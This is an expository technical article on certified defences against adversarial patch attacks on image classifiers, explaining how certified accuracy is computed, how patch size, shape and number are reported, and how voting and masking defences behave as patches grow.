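# Certified accuracy and patch size: measuring, reporting and comparing the robustness curves of patch defences

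## What certified accuracy against patches measures

An adversarial patch is a small area of an image that an attacker fills with pixels chosen to make an image classifier (a program that gives each picture one label from a fixed list) return a wrong label. An attacker can also print the patch and stick it on a real object. Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023), in *Certifiably Robust Perception Against Adversarial Patch Attacks*, give the example of stickers that make a classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit of 45. A certified patch defence is a classifier, or a procedure wrapped around one, with a method for proving that no patch of a stated size can make it return a wrong label for a given image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which this proof succeeds, and it falls as the patch grows.

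### The attacker

Most work on these defences assumes the same attacker. The attacker picks one square, $p$ pixels on a side, anywhere in an image $n$ pixels on a side, and sets the pixels inside it to any values at all. The pixels outside stay as they were. The attacker knows the whole defence, including the model's weights, and may choose a new position and new content for every image. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, write the set of images within this attacker's reach as

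$$A_p(x)=\{\,r\odot x+(1-r)\odot x' \;:\; r\in R_p,\ x'\text{ any image}\,\}$$

Here $r$ is a grid with 0 inside the square and 1 everywhere else, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and $R_p$ holds one such grid for each position of the square.

A test with actual attacks can only sample the set of possible patched images, which is too large to try in full. Most classifiers for ImageNet, the usual large benchmark, take images at 224 × 224 pixels. A square patch 32 pixels wide then has $(224-32+1)^2 = 37{,}249$ possible positions and, with three colour channels of 256 levels each, $256^{3072}$ possible fillings at each position.

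Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, showed how misleading the sample can be. They used 42 × 42 patches on ImageNet to attack Local Gradient Smoothing, a defence that suppresses areas where neighbouring pixels change sharply. Accuracy was 78% under an attack that ignored the smoothing step, but fell to 14% when the attack took that step into account. For a second defence, Digital Watermarking, accuracy fell from 56% to 13% in the same way. The attacker was also weak, because it could only place patches in the corners of the image.

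### Certificate, certified accuracy, clean accuracy

Write $D$ for the defended classifier and $(x,y)$ for an image with its true label. A certificate at patch side $p$ is a proof that $D(x')=y$ for every $x'$ in $A_p(x)$. Let $c_p(x,y)$ equal 1 if the defence's certification procedure finds such a proof and 0 if it doesn't. Over $N$ test images,

$$\text{clean accuracy}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \mathbf 1[D(x_i)=y_i],\qquad C(p)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N c_p(x_i,y_i)$$

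In words, clean accuracy is the share of unattacked images that the defended model labels correctly, and certified accuracy $C(p)$ is the share with a certificate at side $p$. (Some defences promise only to raise an alert when a patch does harm, which is a weaker guarantee.)

The attacker can leave the image unchanged, so $x$ itself belongs to $A_p(x)$. The defence therefore classifies every certified image correctly when there is no attack, and $C(p)$ can never exceed clean accuracy. Both sums are divided by all $N$ images, including those the classifier gets wrong without an attack. The certification procedure runs on the clean image and accounts for every patched version of it without running an attack.

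Here is an invented test set of ten images.

| Image | Clean label | Certificate at 16 px | Certificate at 32 px | Largest side with a certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | yes | yes | 60 |
| 2 | right | yes | yes | 48 |
| 3 | right | yes | yes | 40 |
| 4 | right | yes | yes | 32 |
| 5 | right | yes | no | 24 |
| 6 | right | yes | no | 20 |
| 7 | right | no | no | 8 |
| 8 | right | no | no | none |
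| 9 | wrong | no | no | none |
| 10 | wrong | no | no | none |

Clean accuracy is 80%, and certified accuracy is 60% at 16 pixels and 40% at 32. Dividing by the eight correctly classified images instead of all ten would raise the 40% to 50%, but that is a different quantity and makes the defence look better.

The classifier labels images 5 to 8 correctly, but the procedure found no proof that these labels withstand every 32-pixel patch. For each image, this could mean that some such patch fools the classifier, or that none exists and the proof method is too crude to show it.

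### Why it is a lower bound

Suppose someone now attacks all ten images with 32-pixel patches and manages to flip images 5 and 8. Accuracy under that attack is 60%. Images 1 to 4 cannot fall to any attack, 9 and 10 were wrong already, and the status of 6 and 7 is still unknown. Accuracy against the best possible attacker is therefore somewhere between 40% and 60%. In general,

$$C(p)\;\le\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\min_{x'\in A_p(x_i)}\mathbf 1[D(x')=y_i]\;\le\;\text{accuracy under any one attack in the set}$$

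The middle term is the quantity of interest, but Chiang and colleagues note that computing it directly is generally intractable. A better attack can only lower the right-hand side, and a better proof method can only raise the left.

Certified accuracy is sometimes close to accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 photographs in ten classes, Chiang and colleagues certified 24.9% of images against 5 × 5 patches, and their attack left 29.1% correct (on a random sample of 400 images). The gap can also be much larger. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) applied one defence to two versions of the same network, using patches that cover 2.4% of the image. With normal training, the defence certified 4.8% of images and classified 74.6% correctly under attack. After training on masked images, the figures were 60.0% and 85.7%, so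 certified accuracy rose by 55 points and accuracy under attack by 11. The patches targeted the undefended model, though, so a tailored attack would probably leave far fewer images correct in both cases. A certified accuracy of 4.8% shows that the defence's guarantee covers too few images to rely on, but it is poor evidence that the model is easy to fool.

The bound needs true labels, because a proof that the output cannot change does not show that the output is correct. True labels are available for a test set but not for a live camera image. In *MRCert*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) built a defence that issues certificates on live inputs by using the classifier's own output in place of the true label. Such a certificate guarantees only that the label will not change, so a wrong label can also be certified if the classifier misreads the underlying picture. Zhou and colleagues warn that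 an attacker could exploit this in defences with low clean accuracy. For the same reason, Xiang and colleagues treat certified accuracy on a test set as an estimate of how robust the defence will be in use, not as a guarantee for any individual picture.

The bound also applies only to patches that fit inside a $p$-pixel square. A certificate at 32 pixels therefore covers a 20-pixel patch, and a patch of any other shape that fits inside the 32-pixel square, but it gives no information about a 33-pixel patch. This limit matters in practice because, as Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues observe, a patch on a road sign can take up more of the image as the vehicle approaches.

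### The curve

The certified-accuracy curve is $C(p)$ plotted against $p$. When one fixed defence produces every point, the curve has a simple reading. A certificate at one size is already a certificate at every smaller size, so the certificates nest, and each image has a single largest side $P(x_i,y_i)$ at which its certificate still holds (count it as 0 if there is none). Then for $p \ge 1$

$$C(p)=\frac{\#\{\,i : P(x_i,y_i)\ge p\,\}}{N}$$

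At each patch side $p$, the curve gives the share of images whose largest certified side is at least $p$. Statisticians call this a survival curve, with patch side in place of age and loss of the certificate in place of death.

The last column of the table gives the whole curve for the ten images. The curve is at 70% up to 8 pixels, 60% up to 20, 50% up to 24, 40% up to 32, and so on down to zero past 60. At each step down, one image loses its certificate. The drop between two sizes is the share of images whose limit lies between them, and the curve can never rise. It starts 10 points below clean accuracy because image 8 has no certificate at any size.

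The slope of a curve reflects how many images reach their limit, the largest patch size at which they can be certified, as patches grow. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) plots curves for patch sizes up to 96 pixels, using certificates that the true label stays among the classifier's top few guesses. One defence's certified accuracy falls almost linearly and is still between 29.9% and 57.3% at 96 pixels. If a single configuration produced each of those curves, the images' limits are spread fairly evenly over the range, and there is no size at which certification suddenly fails for many images.

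None of this holds if the researchers rebuilt the defence for each patch size. An image might then be certified at 32 pixels but not at 16, because the two results come from different defences. Clean accuracy often reveals the rebuilding, because unpatched images don't depend on $p$ and a fixed defence therefore has only one clean accuracy. In the ImageNet results of Zhou and colleagues, one defence has a clean accuracy of 71.4% at both 16 and 32 pixels, while another moves from 81.6% to 81.4%, which shows that the second defence changed between the two sizes.

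### From interval bounds to masks

Chiang and colleagues published the first certified patch defence. For a given patch position, they let every pixel inside the square take any value from 0 to 1, kept the other pixels fixed, and computed layer by layer the interval in which each number inside the network must lie. If the lowest possible score of the true label is at least the highest possible score of every other label, no patch in that position can cause an error. An image is certified if this holds for every position. On small images, they certified 91.6% of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, against 2 × 2 patches, and their largest model reached 30.3% on CIFAR-10 against 5 × 5 patches. But the intervals are loose, training takes a lot of computation, and they thought the method was unlikely to scale to ImageNet.

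Voting defences, which classify many small pieces of the image separately and count the votes, did scale. One patch can corrupt only a limited number of votes, but each vote is based on very little of the image. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2022) describes a leading earlier method that certified 13.9% of ImageNet against patches covering 2% of the image (about 32 × 32 pixels) and lost 30% of standard accuracy. Better networks improved the results considerably. Zhou and colleagues list three later voting defences with certified accuracies between 38.3% and 41.4% at 32 pixels and clean accuracies of around 70%.

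Masking defences cover parts of the image and check whether the predicted label stays the same. Xiang and colleagues reached 62.1% certified and 83.9% clean accuracy at the 2% patch size. Without the defence, their classifier's clean accuracy is only about a point higher. Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, kept the same certificate but trained the classifier on the masks it handled worst, which raised certified accuracy to 63.1%. An undated leaderboard by Xiang, *patch defense leaderboard*, lists a variant of their method at 64.9%, compared with 45.4% for the best defence that doesn't need to know the patch size in advance. *PatchCURE* (2023) lets users trade some of this robustness for speed. Masking was still ahead in October 2026, when Zhou and colleagues measured 53.4% for PatchCURE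 at 32 pixels and 41.2% for the voting defence they regard as the state of the art.

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports 75.5% at the 2% size, which would be a lead of more than ten points. Its theorems prove that at least $k$ masks cover any patch. When the masked copies disagree, the defence returns a label that exactly $k$ of them share or, if there is none, the majority label. The patch is still at least partly visible in all the other copies, so an attacker who controls those predictions could give a wrong label exactly $k$ votes. The attacker could also add a vote to the right label, so that it no longer has exactly $k$, and make a wrong label the majority. The theorems don't rule out either attack, so the 75.5% doesn't count as certified accuracy in the sense defined above until someone closes this gap.

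### Two falling curves

So far the comparisons have mostly been at one patch size, which can mislead because the ranking of defences can change with size. Zhou and colleagues tested their masking defence MRCert and the voting defence VOT-CrossCert on the same ImageNet images. Against 16-pixel patches, certified accuracy was 57.8% for MRCert and 50.9% for VOT-CrossCert. Against 32-pixel patches, VOT-CrossCert led by 41.2% to 39.5%. On clean images, MRCert was right 81.3% of the time and VOT-CrossCert 71.4%. Someone concerned with small patches would therefore choose MRCert, while someone who needs a guarantee at 32 pixels has to weigh VOT-CrossCert's 1.7-point lead in certified accuracy against 9.9 points of lost accuracy on clean images.

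That case is easy because one team measured both defences under one protocol. More often the two curves come from different papers, which may state patch size in different units, certify different guarantees, or retune one defence at every point but not the other. Both curves fall as patch size grows, and the reader has to judge which defence is better and for what purpose.

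## Stating the patch size: units, shape and number

Researchers give patch size in two units. "A 32-pixel patch" gives the side of a square, while "a 2% patch" gives the share of the image's pixels that the square covers. If the image is $n$ pixels on a side and the patch takes up a share $f$ of its pixels, then $p^2 = f n^2$, so

$$p = n\sqrt f$$

The result is rarely a whole number, so authors round it. These are the usual sizes:

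| Image | Stated share | $n\sqrt f$ | Side used | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 224 px | 1% | 22.4 | 23 | 1.05% |
| ImageNet, 224 px | 2% | 31.7 | 32 | 2.04% |
| ImageNet, 224 px | 3% | 38.8 | 39 | 3.03% |
| CIFAR, 32 px | 0.4% | 2.02 | 2 | 0.39% |
| CIFAR, 32 px | 2.4% | 4.96 | 5 | 2.44% |
| CIFAR enlarged to 224 px | 0.4% | 14.2 | 14 | 0.39% |
| CIFAR enlarged to 224 px | 2.4% | 34.7 | 35 | 2.44% |

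Lyu and colleagues were still using these shares in November 2025. Rounding the patch to whole pixels matters little on an image 224 pixels wide, but on one 32 pixels wide, a 3-pixel square patch covers 0.88% of the image, more than twice as much as a 2-pixel one.

A patch's side length in pixels means little without the side length of the image. A 5 × 5 patch covers 2.4% of a CIFAR image but 3.2% of an MNIST image, which is 28 pixels wide. On ImageNet, Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, tested 42-pixel patches on images 299 pixels wide, covering 1.97% of the image. Metzen and Yatsura (2021), in *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers*, used images 224 pixels wide, so for the comparison they chose 32-pixel patches, which cover a similar 2.04%. A 42-pixel patch would have covered 3.5% of their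 images.

If images are resized, the patch size also depends on whether the attacker acts before or after resizing. Xiang and colleagues enlarge CIFAR images from 32 to 224 pixels by bicubic interpolation, which computes each new pixel from the four nearest old ones along each axis. A 5-pixel patch corresponds to a 35-pixel patch only if the attacker works on the enlarged image. If the attacker changes a 5 × 5 square in the original, interpolation can spread the change 10 pixels beyond the corresponding 35-pixel square on every side. The change is then up to 55 pixels wide, and a certificate for 35-pixel patches on the enlarged image doesn't cover it.

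### Side or area on the axis

Doubling the side of a square quadruples its area, so a curve changes shape when the horizontal axis changes unit. The table below takes the ImageNet results that Xiang and colleagues report for their best model and works out the slope both ways. (They refitted the masks for each size.)

| Side (px) | Share of image | Certified accuracy | Points lost per extra pixel of side | Points lost per extra 1% of area |
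|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 1.05% | 66.4% | | |
| 32 | 2.04% | 62.1% | 0.48 | 4.4 |
| 39 | 3.03% | 59.0% | 0.44 | 3.1 |
| 64 | 8.16% | 46.1% | 0.52 | 2.5 |
| 112 | 25.0% | 20.5% | 0.53 | 1.5 |

This curve is nearly straight when plotted against the patch's side length. When plotted against area, it drops steeply and then levels off, so a reader could easily conclude that the defence becomes more effective as patches grow. The choice of axis also changes any summary score that averages over the curve.

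For square patches at a single image size, side length is usually the better axis. Quantities inside the defences, such as the width of a mask or the number of vertical bands a patch can touch, grow in step with the side. A side axis also gives more space to the sizes that most papers test. On an axis that runs to 112 pixels, the three standard ImageNet sizes fall between 21% and 35% of the way along, while on the matching area axis all three fall in the first eighth.

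Area is more useful for comparing patches of different shapes, or one patch with several, because equal areas contain the same number of attacked pixels. It also allows comparison across image sizes, but so does the patch's side as a fraction of the image's side, $p/n$, and $p/n$ keeps the straight line. Both can be written as percentages, so the label has to name the unit. A 32-pixel patch that spans 14% of the image's width covers 2% of its area.

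Loose descriptions of patch size cause confusion. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models*, the 2025 paper that introduced the voting defence CostCert, describes the same 96-pixel patch on a 224-pixel image as about a quarter of the area, as 16% of it, and as close to a fifth. The correct figure is $96^2/224^2 = 18.4\%$. A reader converting back to pixels would get 112 from a quarter and 90 from 16%, and certified accuracy differs by about 12 points between those two sizes on the curve in the table above. Xiang and colleagues call a 112-pixel patch "half of the image size", which is true of the side but not of the area.

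### The same area in another shape

A patch's area, even when stated correctly, doesn't determine how hard the patch is to defend against. Xiang and colleagues tested this on 500 random images from each of three datasets. ImageNette, in the table below, is an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Attacker | ImageNet | ImageNette | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 1% square | 68.2% | 96.6% | 92.6% |
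| Any one rectangle of up to 1% | 49.8% | 91.8% | 82.6% |
| One 2% square | 63.2% | 95.6% | 91.2% |
| Two 1% squares | 45.8% | 89.2% | 76.6% |

On ImageNet, allowing the patch to be any rectangle instead of a square, with no increase in area, lowered certified accuracy by 18.4 points. For comparison, a single square must be about 56 pixels wide, or 6% of the image, before certified accuracy on the main curve falls to 50%. The sample is small, but its figures for squares are within two points of those for the full test set, so chance can't explain a gap this large.

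The defence's proof requires at least one mask to hide the whole patch, wherever it is. Thousands of rectangles fit into 1% of a 224×224 image (501 pixels), from a line one pixel high to a 22×22 square. Xiang and colleagues cover them all with six shapes. They group the rectangles by height, and each shape is as tall as the tallest rectangle in its group and as wide as the widest.

| Patch height | Greatest possible width | Covering shape (height × width) | Share of image |
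|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 224 (the whole image) | 5 × 224 | 2.2% |
| 6–12 | 83, since 6 × 84 > 501 | 12 × 83 | 2.0% |
| 13–23 | 38, since 13 × 39 > 501 | 23 × 38 | 1.7% |
| 24–39 | 20, since 24 × 21 > 501 | 39 × 20 | 1.6% |
| 40–84 | 12, since 40 × 13 > 501 | 84 × 12 | 2.0% |
| 85–224 | 5, since 85 × 6 > 501 | 224 × 5 | 2.2% |

The ranges include every possible height, so every allowed rectangle fits inside one of the six shapes. The defence builds masks for each shape and certifies an image only if the classifier labels it correctly under every pair of masks.

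Some of the 18-point loss seems to come from the method of proof. Each covering shape takes up between 1.6% and 2.2% of the image (last column), although the patch never exceeds 1%. A larger set of closer-fitting shapes would hide less of the image and might therefore raise the 49.8%, but would mean more masks to check.

### Two patches

In the two-patch comparison, neither attacker is simply stronger than the other. Two 23-pixel squares have about as many pixels as one 32-pixel square and can reach two opposite corners at once, which the single square can't, but they can't cover the whole 32-pixel square. This defence lost 17.4 points on ImageNet when about the same number of pixels was spread over two places.

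The reason is that certifying against more patches requires masking more of the image. For one patch, the classifier must be correct under every pair of masks. Hiding two patches takes two masks, and the proof doubles that number, so the classifier must be correct under every combination of up to four. With 36 masks, the number of masked predictions per image rises from 666 for one patch to 66,711 for two.

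The size of the penalty depends on the guarantee. In *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on 5,000 ImageNet images with HiCert, a defence that guarantees only an alert. They reused the six-shape cover and held the attacker's total area at 1%, so each of their two squares was half the size of those above. Certified accuracy fell only slightly, from 82.0% for one square to 81.1% for any rectangle and 80.2% for two squares.

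Guarding against stronger attackers mainly increased false alerts. When guarding against one square, HiCert raised an alert on 47.1% of the clean images that the model classified correctly. This rose to 55.6% for any rectangle and 61.2% for two squares. HiCert raises an alert if any masked copy of the image gets a different label or a low confidence score, and a stronger attacker means more masked copies or more hidden pixels in each. Patch shape and number affect this defence much more than its certified accuracy alone suggests.

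### A thin strip against vertical bands

Patch shape matters most for voting defences. In the version that worked best for Levine and Feizi, a classifier sees only a full-height vertical band of the image, $s$ pixels wide. It votes once at each of the $n$ possible band positions, with bands wrapping around at the edge. A patch can change a vote only if it overlaps the band used for that vote.

Take a patch $a$ pixels high and $b$ pixels wide. A band touches it if the band starts at one of the patch's $b$ columns or at one of the $s-1$ columns just to the left. The number of votes at risk is therefore

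$$\Delta = \min(n,\; b+s-1)$$

The height $a$ doesn't appear because every band runs from top to bottom. With the 19-pixel bands used for CostCert on a 224-pixel image, a 32-pixel square puts 50 votes at risk. A vertical line one pixel wide and 224 high puts only 19 at risk, but the same line laid horizontally puts all 224 at risk.

This horizontal strip covers 1/224 of the image, or 0.45%, less than half the area of the smallest standard ImageNet patch. But it removes every certificate, because the proof requires the right label to lead by twice the number of votes at risk, and the strip puts every vote at risk. The strip might still fail as an actual attack, since it changes only one row of pixels in each band, but the certificate counts a vote as lost if the patch touches its band at all. Vertical strips would cause the same problem for horizontal bands.

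Less extreme strips lower certified accuracy nearly as much. Metzen and Yatsura varied the proportions of CIFAR-10 patches with an area of 24 pixels, about that of the usual 5 × 5 square. With vertical bands, certified accuracy fell close to zero for patches 24 pixels wide and 1 high, and for patches 12 wide and 2 high. By the formula, the 12-pixel-wide patch touches 15 of the 32 bands if the bands are 4 pixels wide, so the right label would need a lead of 30 votes out of 32.

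Their own defence, BagCert, certified at least 40% of images at every proportion they tried. It votes over small squares, 7 × 7 pixels in the version they tested, so the number of votes a patch can affect depends on both its height and its width. A 5 × 5 patch touches $11 \times 11 = 121$ of the 1,024 squares and a 24 × 1 patch touches $30 \times 7 = 210$, whichever way it lies, so the longer patch lowers certified accuracy noticeably but not drastically.

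Metzen and Yatsura see no reason for an attacker to prefer square patches, so they don't count vertical-band voting as a general patch defence, although it does better than BagCert's kind of voting in some tests on squares. Their view seems right for anyone choosing a defence to deploy. A curve for square patches can still be a fair measure of progress against them, as long as it is labelled as a square-patch curve.

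### How far a square result carries over

A certificate for a square helps little against elongated patches, which fit only inside much larger squares. A 12 × 41 rectangle covers 1% of a 224-pixel image, while the smallest square that contains it covers 3.3%. Determining the certified accuracy for a shape that doesn't fit inside the certified square requires running the certification again for that shape.

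Chiang and colleagues used their interval-bound defence to train models against square patches, then certified them against other shapes with the same number of pixels, though some rectangles had slightly more. For rectangles, they report the worst result across several aspect ratios.

| Data and pixel count | Square | Rectangle | Line | Diamond | Parallelogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 16 | 69.4% | 55.4% | 46.7% | 68.1% | 70.2% |
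| MNIST, 25 | 59.7% | 50.9% | 32.4% | 53.6% | 55.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 16 | 36.9% | 29.0% | 32.1% | 35.7% | 36.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 25 | 30.3% | 25.1% | 29.0% | 30.1% | 30.7% |

They conclude that robustness carries over surprisingly well, with losses of no more than 5% on MNIST and 6% on CIFAR-10 in most cases. That is fair for CIFAR-10, but on MNIST it holds for only six of the eleven comparisons (including three with 4-pixel patches, where shape made almost no difference), and a 25-pixel line nearly halves certified accuracy. Compact shapes such as diamonds behave much like squares, but long ones may not. Each column gives certified accuracy against an attacker who uses only one kind of shape. An attacker free to choose among them would reduce it to the lowest figure in the row, or further if different images fail against different shapes.

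### What to state

A statement of patch size is complete if a reader could use it to list every allowed patch. This requires the patch's height and width in pixels, the side length of the image after resizing, the permitted shapes, the number of patches and their allowed positions. Positions matter because an attacker confined to the corners has only four places to put the patch. If the pipeline resizes images, the statement should also include whether the attacker acts before or after resizing.

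One sentence is enough to state the size, shape and number of patches. For example, *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* allows one square patch with any content at any location, 5 × 5 pixels on 32 × 32 inputs and 20 × 20 on 128 × 128 inputs, and adds that both cover 2.4% of the image.

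## How certified accuracy falls in voting defences

A voting defence certifies an image when changing every vote a patch can reach would not overturn the correct label's lead. A larger patch reaches more votes, so the lead has to be larger too. The shape of the curve therefore depends on how quickly the number of reachable votes grows with the patch and how large the leads are on the test images. Levine and Feizi's band voting, called derandomized smoothing, is the easiest case to work through. Below, $p$ is the side of a square patch and $b$ is the width of a band.

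### From votes to a certificate

The classifier votes once on each of the $n$ vertical bands, with the rest of the image blanked out, and the label with the most votes wins. One square patch can touch at most $\Delta = p+b-1$ bands, and this number is the attack budget. An image gets a certificate if the right label leads every other label by more than $2\Delta$ votes.

With $v_c(x)$ for the number of votes that label $c$ receives, the condition for an image with true label $y$ is

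$$v_y(x) \;>\; \max_{c\neq y} v_c(x) + 2\,(p+b-1)$$

The factor of two arises because changing one vote can take it from the right label and give it to the closest rival, which cuts the lead by two. Levine and Feizi's classifier breaks ties in favour of the label that comes first in the class list, so a lead of exactly $2\Delta$ is also enough if the right label comes before its rivals.

The method is called "derandomized" because it classifies every band of an image, which is feasible because there are few of them. Earlier smoothing defences classified a random sample of partly blanked images and had to allow for sampling error. On CIFAR-10 with 5 × 5 patches, counting every vote certified up to 57.4% of images, while estimating the votes from random samples certified at most 50.4%. Both methods used the same kind of classifier, so the seven-point difference comes from the proof.

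Levine and Feizi also let a band abstain if no label scores above a threshold. On MNIST, where many bands are all black, this raised the best certified accuracy from 22.2% to 53.2%, because these bands no longer voted for arbitrary labels. On CIFAR-10, abstaining added less than one percentage point.

### Reading the curve as a spread of leads

The next table applies the condition to a 224-pixel image with bands 19 and 37 pixels wide. The accuracies come from *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* and are for ViT-B, the paper's largest vision transformer. A vision transformer cuts an image into tiles and can skip the blank ones, which suits it to mostly blank images.

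| Patch side | Lead must exceed, $b=19$ | Certified, $b=19$ | Lead must exceed, $b=37$ | Certified, $b=37$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | | 74 | |
| 23 | 82 | 43.8% | 118 | 43.0% |
| 32 | 100 | 38.3% | 136 | 38.2% |
| 39 | 114 | 34.3% | 150 | 34.1% |
| 64 | 164 | | 200 | |
| 75 | 186 | | 222 | |
| 93 | 222 | | 258 (impossible) | |

These margins are hard to reach. With a 32-pixel patch and the narrower bands, the right label needs 163 of the 224 votes if one other label gets all the rest.

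The first row shows why voting curves start so far below clean accuracy. A patch one pixel wide touches 19 bands, so an image needs a lead of more than 38 votes to be certified at any patch size. With 37-pixel bands, it needs a lead of more than 74.

Each drop in certified accuracy between rows is the share of images with leads in a given range. With 19-pixel bands, clean accuracy is 69.3%. This consists of 25.5% of all images with a lead of 82 votes or fewer, 5.5% with a lead of 83 to 100, 4.0% with 101 to 114, and 34.3% with 115 to 224. Each range averages about 0.3% of images per vote. Each extra pixel of patch size raises the required lead by two votes, so certified accuracy falls by about 0.6 percentage points per pixel. If the leads are also evenly spread within the last range, the curve is close to a straight line down to zero.

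With 37-pixel bands, each vote is based on more of the image and is more often right, which raises clean accuracy to 73.2% and produces more near-unanimous counts. Each lead up to 118 votes accounts for about 0.26% of images, compared with 0.46% for each lead from 151 to 224. Wider bands raise both the leads and the lead required for certification, and at the three standard patch sizes the two effects nearly cancel.

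### Where the curve has to end

No lead can exceed $n$ votes. Even a unanimous count therefore earns a certificate only if $n > 2(p+b-1)$, which for even $n$ gives a size limit of

$$p_{\max} = \frac n2 - b$$

This limit is 93 pixels for 19-pixel bands and 75 pixels for 37-pixel bands. The tie rule allows one more pixel, but only when every band votes for the first class in the list. A better network raises the curve but cannot change the limit, which depends only on the widths of the image and the band.

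The experiments in *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* agree with the limit. They used 19-pixel bands and tested patches in steps of 16 pixels. At 96 pixels, neither of the two older voting methods produced a useful certificate for any ImageNet image. CostCert's curves are still above zero at that size because CostCert certifies only that the true label stays among the top few guesses.

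The results at the standard ImageNet patch sizes don't reveal the difference between 93 and 75. The two columns of certified accuracy in the table are never more than 0.8 points apart, and from 23 to 39 pixels accuracy falls slightly less for the wider bands, by 8.9 points against 9.5. A straight line through the results at those two sizes reaches zero at about 97 pixels for the narrow bands, which is nearly right, and at about 100 for the wide ones, which is 25 pixels too high. The wide-band curve falls by 34.1 points between 39 and 76 pixels, or 0.92 per pixel, compared with 0.56 between 23 and 39. Someone choosing between these two settings on the standard results would reasonably take the wider bands for their extra 3.9 points of clean accuracy, but would get no certified protection against an 80-pixel patch.

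The curve can also end in a sudden drop. Levine and Feizi tried bands of up to 11 pixels on CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide. With 11-pixel bands, the size limit is $16-11=5$ pixels, the patch size they tested. A certificate then requires a lead of 31 votes out of 32, or 30 where ties favour the right label, and 46.1% of validation images met this condition. Against 6-pixel patches, only images of the first class with unanimous votes can be certified, and that class makes up a tenth of the dataset. The curve must therefore drop from 46% to 10% or less when the patch grows by one pixel. The model is the same at both sizes, and nothing suggests that 6-pixel patches are far more dangerous than 5-pixel ones. The best band width, 4 pixels, certified 58.1% of images against 5-pixel patches and has a size limit of 12 pixels.

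This also helps explain why Levine and Feizi found a steep trade-off between clean and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the vision-transformer results on ImageNet hardly show one. An 11-pixel band covers a third of the width of a CIFAR image, but a 37-pixel band covers only a sixth of the width of an ImageNet image. At the patch sizes tested, the wide-band CIFAR models were at their limit, while the ImageNet models were well short of theirs.

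Comparisons of band widths need caution because the ViT-B in the table was trained on 19-pixel bands, and only the voting used wider ones. This matters little for vision transformers. When the researchers retrained a smaller one, ViT-S, at widths from 1 to 67 pixels, the best version was only 1.3 points above the 19-pixel one. The training width matters a lot for ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, whose certified accuracy against 32-pixel patches was 19.0% when the bands were widened to 37 pixels for voting alone. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* gives 27% for a version that was also trained on 37-pixel bands.

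### Steps in the curve

Classifying 224 bands for every image is slow, so many implementations use only every fifth or tenth band. For ViT-B with 19-pixel bands, taking every tenth band cuts the time for 1,024 images from 31.5 seconds to 3.2. It also turns the curve into a staircase. If the bands start every $t$ pixels, a patch can touch at most

$$\Delta = \left\lceil \frac{p+b-1}{t} \right\rceil$$

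of them, where the brackets mean rounding up. This number stays the same over a range of patch sizes and then jumps by one. The reported results for ViT-B follow the jumps closely:

| Band width | Spacing | $\Delta$ at 23, 32 and 39 px | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 10 | 5, 5, 6 | 36.9%, 36.9%, 31.4% |
| 37 | 10 | 6, 7, 8 | 41.3%, 36.1%, 30.8% |
| 19 | 5 | 9, 10, 12 | 40.6%, 37.7%, 32.0% |
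| 37 | 5 | 12, 14, 15 | 41.9%, 36.4%, 33.5% |

Every additional band within the patch's reach costs between 5.2 and 5.5 points at a spacing of 10, and a little under 3 points at a spacing of 5. (The paper's appendix prints a formula without the band width. That version would put the flat stretch between 32 and 39 pixels, which contradicts the paper's own results.)

With 19-pixel bands at a spacing of 10, certified accuracy is flat for patch sizes from 23 to 32 pixels, and both endpoints are among the three standard sizes. At 33 pixels the budget rises to 6 and certified accuracy falls to 31.4%, the figure reported for 39 pixels. A plot that joins the three standard points with straight lines shows a plateau and then a gentle slope, which overstates certified accuracy at every size from 33 to 38 pixels.

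In effect, the wider spacing rounds each patch size up to the next step, so the defence needs as large a share of the votes against a 23-pixel patch as against a 32-pixel one. Skipping bands therefore lowers certified accuracy unevenly, by 6.9 points at 23 pixels, 1.4 at 32 and 2.9 at 39. The paper describes the loss as small based on the 32-pixel figures, where it is smallest. The rounding can also reverse a ranking. Against 23-pixel patches, 19-pixel bands are 0.8 points ahead of 37-pixel bands when every band votes, but 4.4 points behind when only every tenth band does.

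The formula also assumes evenly spaced bands, but 224 is not a multiple of 10. If the spaced-out bands wrap around the edge as the full set does, the last band starts only 4 pixels before the first. A 32-pixel patch that starts at column 4 (counting from 0) then touches the six bands that start at 210, 220, 0, 10, 20 and 30. The reported results match a budget of five, so if the implementation does wrap its bands, the correct figure at 32 pixels is 31.4%, not 36.9%. A defence can avoid the problem by using a spacing that divides the image width, such as 7 or 8, or by counting the touched bands for each patch position.

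### Counting separately for each patch position

The $2\Delta$ rule assumes that every vote the patch can reach was for the right label. Often some of those votes had already gone to other labels, and the attacker gains less by changing them. A more precise method checks each patch position separately. It sets aside the votes that the patch touches at that position and checks that the right label's lead among the remaining votes is larger than the number set aside.

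In a small example from Metzen and Yatsura, the right label leads by 5 votes and the patch can touch 3. The $2\Delta$ rule requires a lead of more than 6, so the image gets no certificate. But the three touched votes contribute only 1 to the lead. Without them the right label is still 4 ahead, so it wins by 1 even if the attacker turns all three against it.

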